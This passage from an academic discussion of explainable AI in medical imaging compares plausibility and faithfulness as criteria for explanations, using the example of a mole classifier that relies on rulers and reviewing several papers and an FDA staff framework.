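In their later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg object to pursuing plausibility at all. They argue that whoever supplies an explanation wants to persuade people, while the person receiving it wants to understand the decision. If a model is wrong, a persuasive explanation makes the error harder to reject. They therefore consider pursuing plausibility an ethical issue. Someone who understands the steps the model took can decide whether those steps are plausible.

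The objection is convincing when developers train explanations to resemble clinicians' reasons without checking that the model uses those reasons. It is weaker as an argument against considering human knowledge at all, because Jacovi and Goldberg's own idea of alignment depends on what people expect a name to mean. A score called "atypical network" should behave as dermatologists expect from its name. For this, they need to understand the term but not agree that an atypical network justifies the diagnosis.

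#### The pitfall of plausibility

Wang and Wang (2022), in *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics*, criticise the use of plausibility to measure explanation quality, which they call "the pitfall of plausibility". Human knowledge about an image is independent of the model, so a test based on that knowledge will give a low score to an accurate explanation of a model that reasons strangely. They argue that implausible explanations are the really useful ones, because they can reveal faults.

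Their clearest demonstration uses a linear classifier for handwritten digits, in which each pixel's contribution is its value times its weight. They changed the weights for the top-left pixel so that it made the largest contribution to every class. This added the same amount to each class's score, so the predictions didn't change and accuracy stayed at 79.51%. But the share of images in which the pixel with the largest contribution fell inside the box around the digit dropped from 100% to 0%, even though the explanation accounted exactly for the scores both times.

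The example is somewhat artificial. The corner pixel adds equally to every digit's score, so it doesn't help the model choose a 7 over a 1. In an explanation that compared the two scores, the pixel would cancel out. In a later paper, Jacovi and Goldberg recommend this kind of *contrastive* explanation, which gives the reasons for one class over another. So the 0% partly reflects a decision to explain each class's score separately. In the mole example, the ruler doesn't cancel out because it favours melanoma over nevus. Wang and Wang's main argument still holds there, since a plausibility test would penalise the explanation that exposed the fault.

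Implausible explanations are not generally better than plausible ones, because they can also be unfaithful. For example, an explanation might list a ruler when the model used the pigment network. An implausible explanation is a reason to investigate, and a faithfulness test is needed to show whether the model or the explanation is at fault.

Faithfulness tests can also mislead. In one of Wang and Wang's experiments, masking pixels chosen at random reduced a network's performance faster than masking those that Grad-CAM ranked as most important. They think this happened largely because images with scattered missing pixels are strange. They advise researchers not to claim that explanations of deep networks are faithful until there is a reliable way to establish it. That seems too strict for a concept bottleneck's label head, whose calculation is known exactly, but it's reasonable for the concept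 predictor.

#### The case for keeping plausibility

Dembinsky and colleagues keep plausibility as one of seven requirements because it helps people accept and interpret explanations. They put fidelity (faithfulness) first because an explanation that doesn't have to be correct could be completely arbitrary. They place plausibility later because it makes an explanation easier to understand but doesn't show that it is reliable.

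The survey by Dembinsky and colleagues also shows how often researchers mix plausibility and fidelity. The most common type of test, with 119 references, compares explanations with known or annotated answers. Dembinsky and colleagues list it under both, but warn that comparisons with human annotations tend to reflect plausibility. These tests need the same distinction as concept accuracy, between artificial datasets, which can establish the correct explanation, and clinicians' annotations, which show what the clinicians thought.

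Getting clinicians to accept explanations is a weak reason to require plausibility, because they should reject an explanation that lists the ruler as a reason for the diagnosis. A better reason is that clinicians need to understand explanations, and they would learn nothing from a list of hundreds of unnamed numbers, even if it were faithful.

Rizzo and colleagues call plausibility "important, yet not indispensable". They say alignment with human intuition is optional for an interpretation but necessary for the explanation that users finally see. That explanation can still list the ruler, because they define plausibility as alignment with the user's understanding of how the *model* works, not with medical knowledge. A dermatologist can easily understand that a model has learned to associate rulers with melanoma and still think it's a terrible way to diagnose melanoma.

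Much of the dispute therefore comes from using "plausibility" for both the requirement that explanations be understandable and the requirement that they agree with medical knowledge. Only the second is incompatible with faithfulness, when the model itself conflicts with that knowledge.

### Scoring each quality separately

The framework for medical imaging in *Evaluating Explainability*, by staff of the US Food and Drug Administration writing in their own name, gives explanations separate scores for four qualities:

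1. Consistency: whether similar images get similar explanations.
2. Plausibility: how well the explanation matches human annotations or other reference answers.
3. Fidelity: how well it matches the model's internal workings.
4. Usefulness: whether it helps clinicians with their task.

The argument for separate scores uses an example similar to the ruler. A classifier might distinguish sick patients from healthy ones by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that highlighted this information would have low plausibility and high fidelity. It could get an average combined score even though it reveals a serious fault in the classifier.

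However, the framework recommends testing the qualities in the order above and involving clinicians only after an explanation has passed the first three. An implausible explanation "may lack meaningful insight", even if it matches the model. Anyone who filters explanations in this order could discard the heatmap of patient information before testing its fidelity.

The stated purpose of the order is to save resources, especially clinicians' time. But developers can measure the first three qualities on existing data, and only usefulness needs a new study with clinicians. They could measure both plausibility and fidelity every time with little extra work. If an explanation scored low on plausibility and high on fidelity, they could investigate the model before asking clinicians to use it.

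The framework's demonstration compares two heatmap methods on 150 synthetic mammograms, half of them with a lesion. The same method did better on both plausibility and fidelity, so the demonstration doesn't show how the framework handles a conflict between the two. It also doesn't test usefulness or include concept explanations. The framework leaves developers to choose and justify their own pass marks.

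Separate averages can also hide disagreements. Suppose 80 of 100 explanations are plausible and 80 are faithful. The same 80 could be both, or 20 could be plausible but unfaithful. A model of the second kind would mislead clinicians much more often. Reporting the number of explanations in each of the four combinations would reveal the difference.

I expect that one fidelity score won't be enough for a concept bottleneck, because a researcher needs to know both whether each concept score measures the concept it is named after and whether the predicted label depends on that score.

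### Is there a trade-off?

Whether faithfulness and plausibility conflict depends mainly on the model. Wang and Wang point out that if a model's reasoning makes sense to people, a faithful explanation of it will too. If the mole model responds to the pigment network, the developer doesn't have to choose between the two qualities. If it responds to the ruler, no explanation, however it is worded, can be both faithful and convincing as a medical reason, though retraining the model might resolve the conflict.

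Retraining could make the model's reasoning sounder but reduce its accuracy on the original clinic's photographs, where the ruler helps to predict melanoma. In a clinic that puts a ruler beside every mole, the ruler would not help to predict melanoma, so the retrained model could well be more accurate.

The trade-off between completeness and ease of reading is more persistent. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) argues that users may benefit more from explanations that fit their context and existing knowledge than from exhaustive detail about the algorithm, and recommends "trading completeness rather than fidelity". Dembinsky and colleagues, however, count completeness as part of fidelity, because leaving out an important reason gives a false picture of the decision.

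In the model with a ruler concept, omitting the veil from the explanation is harmless. The veil contributes only 0.15, so the explanation becomes shorter and its meaning barely changes. If the ruler is omitted because dermatologists would find it odd, the explanation still lists streaks, network and veil. Each line is true, because all three concepts raised the logit. But without the ruler's contribution, the logit would be −1.05 and the probability of melanoma 0.26, so the listed reasons wouldn't support the label.

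Developers can therefore shorten an explanation by removing the smallest contributions, but not the least plausible ones. Similarly, US credit law requires lenders who turn down an applicant to state the principal reasons. Shanklin and colleagues quote the official guidance that "no factor that was a principal reason for adverse action may be excluded". The requirement is partly meant to discourage discrimination, because a lender who could substitute a more acceptable reason could hide that the real one was a protected characteristic, such as race.
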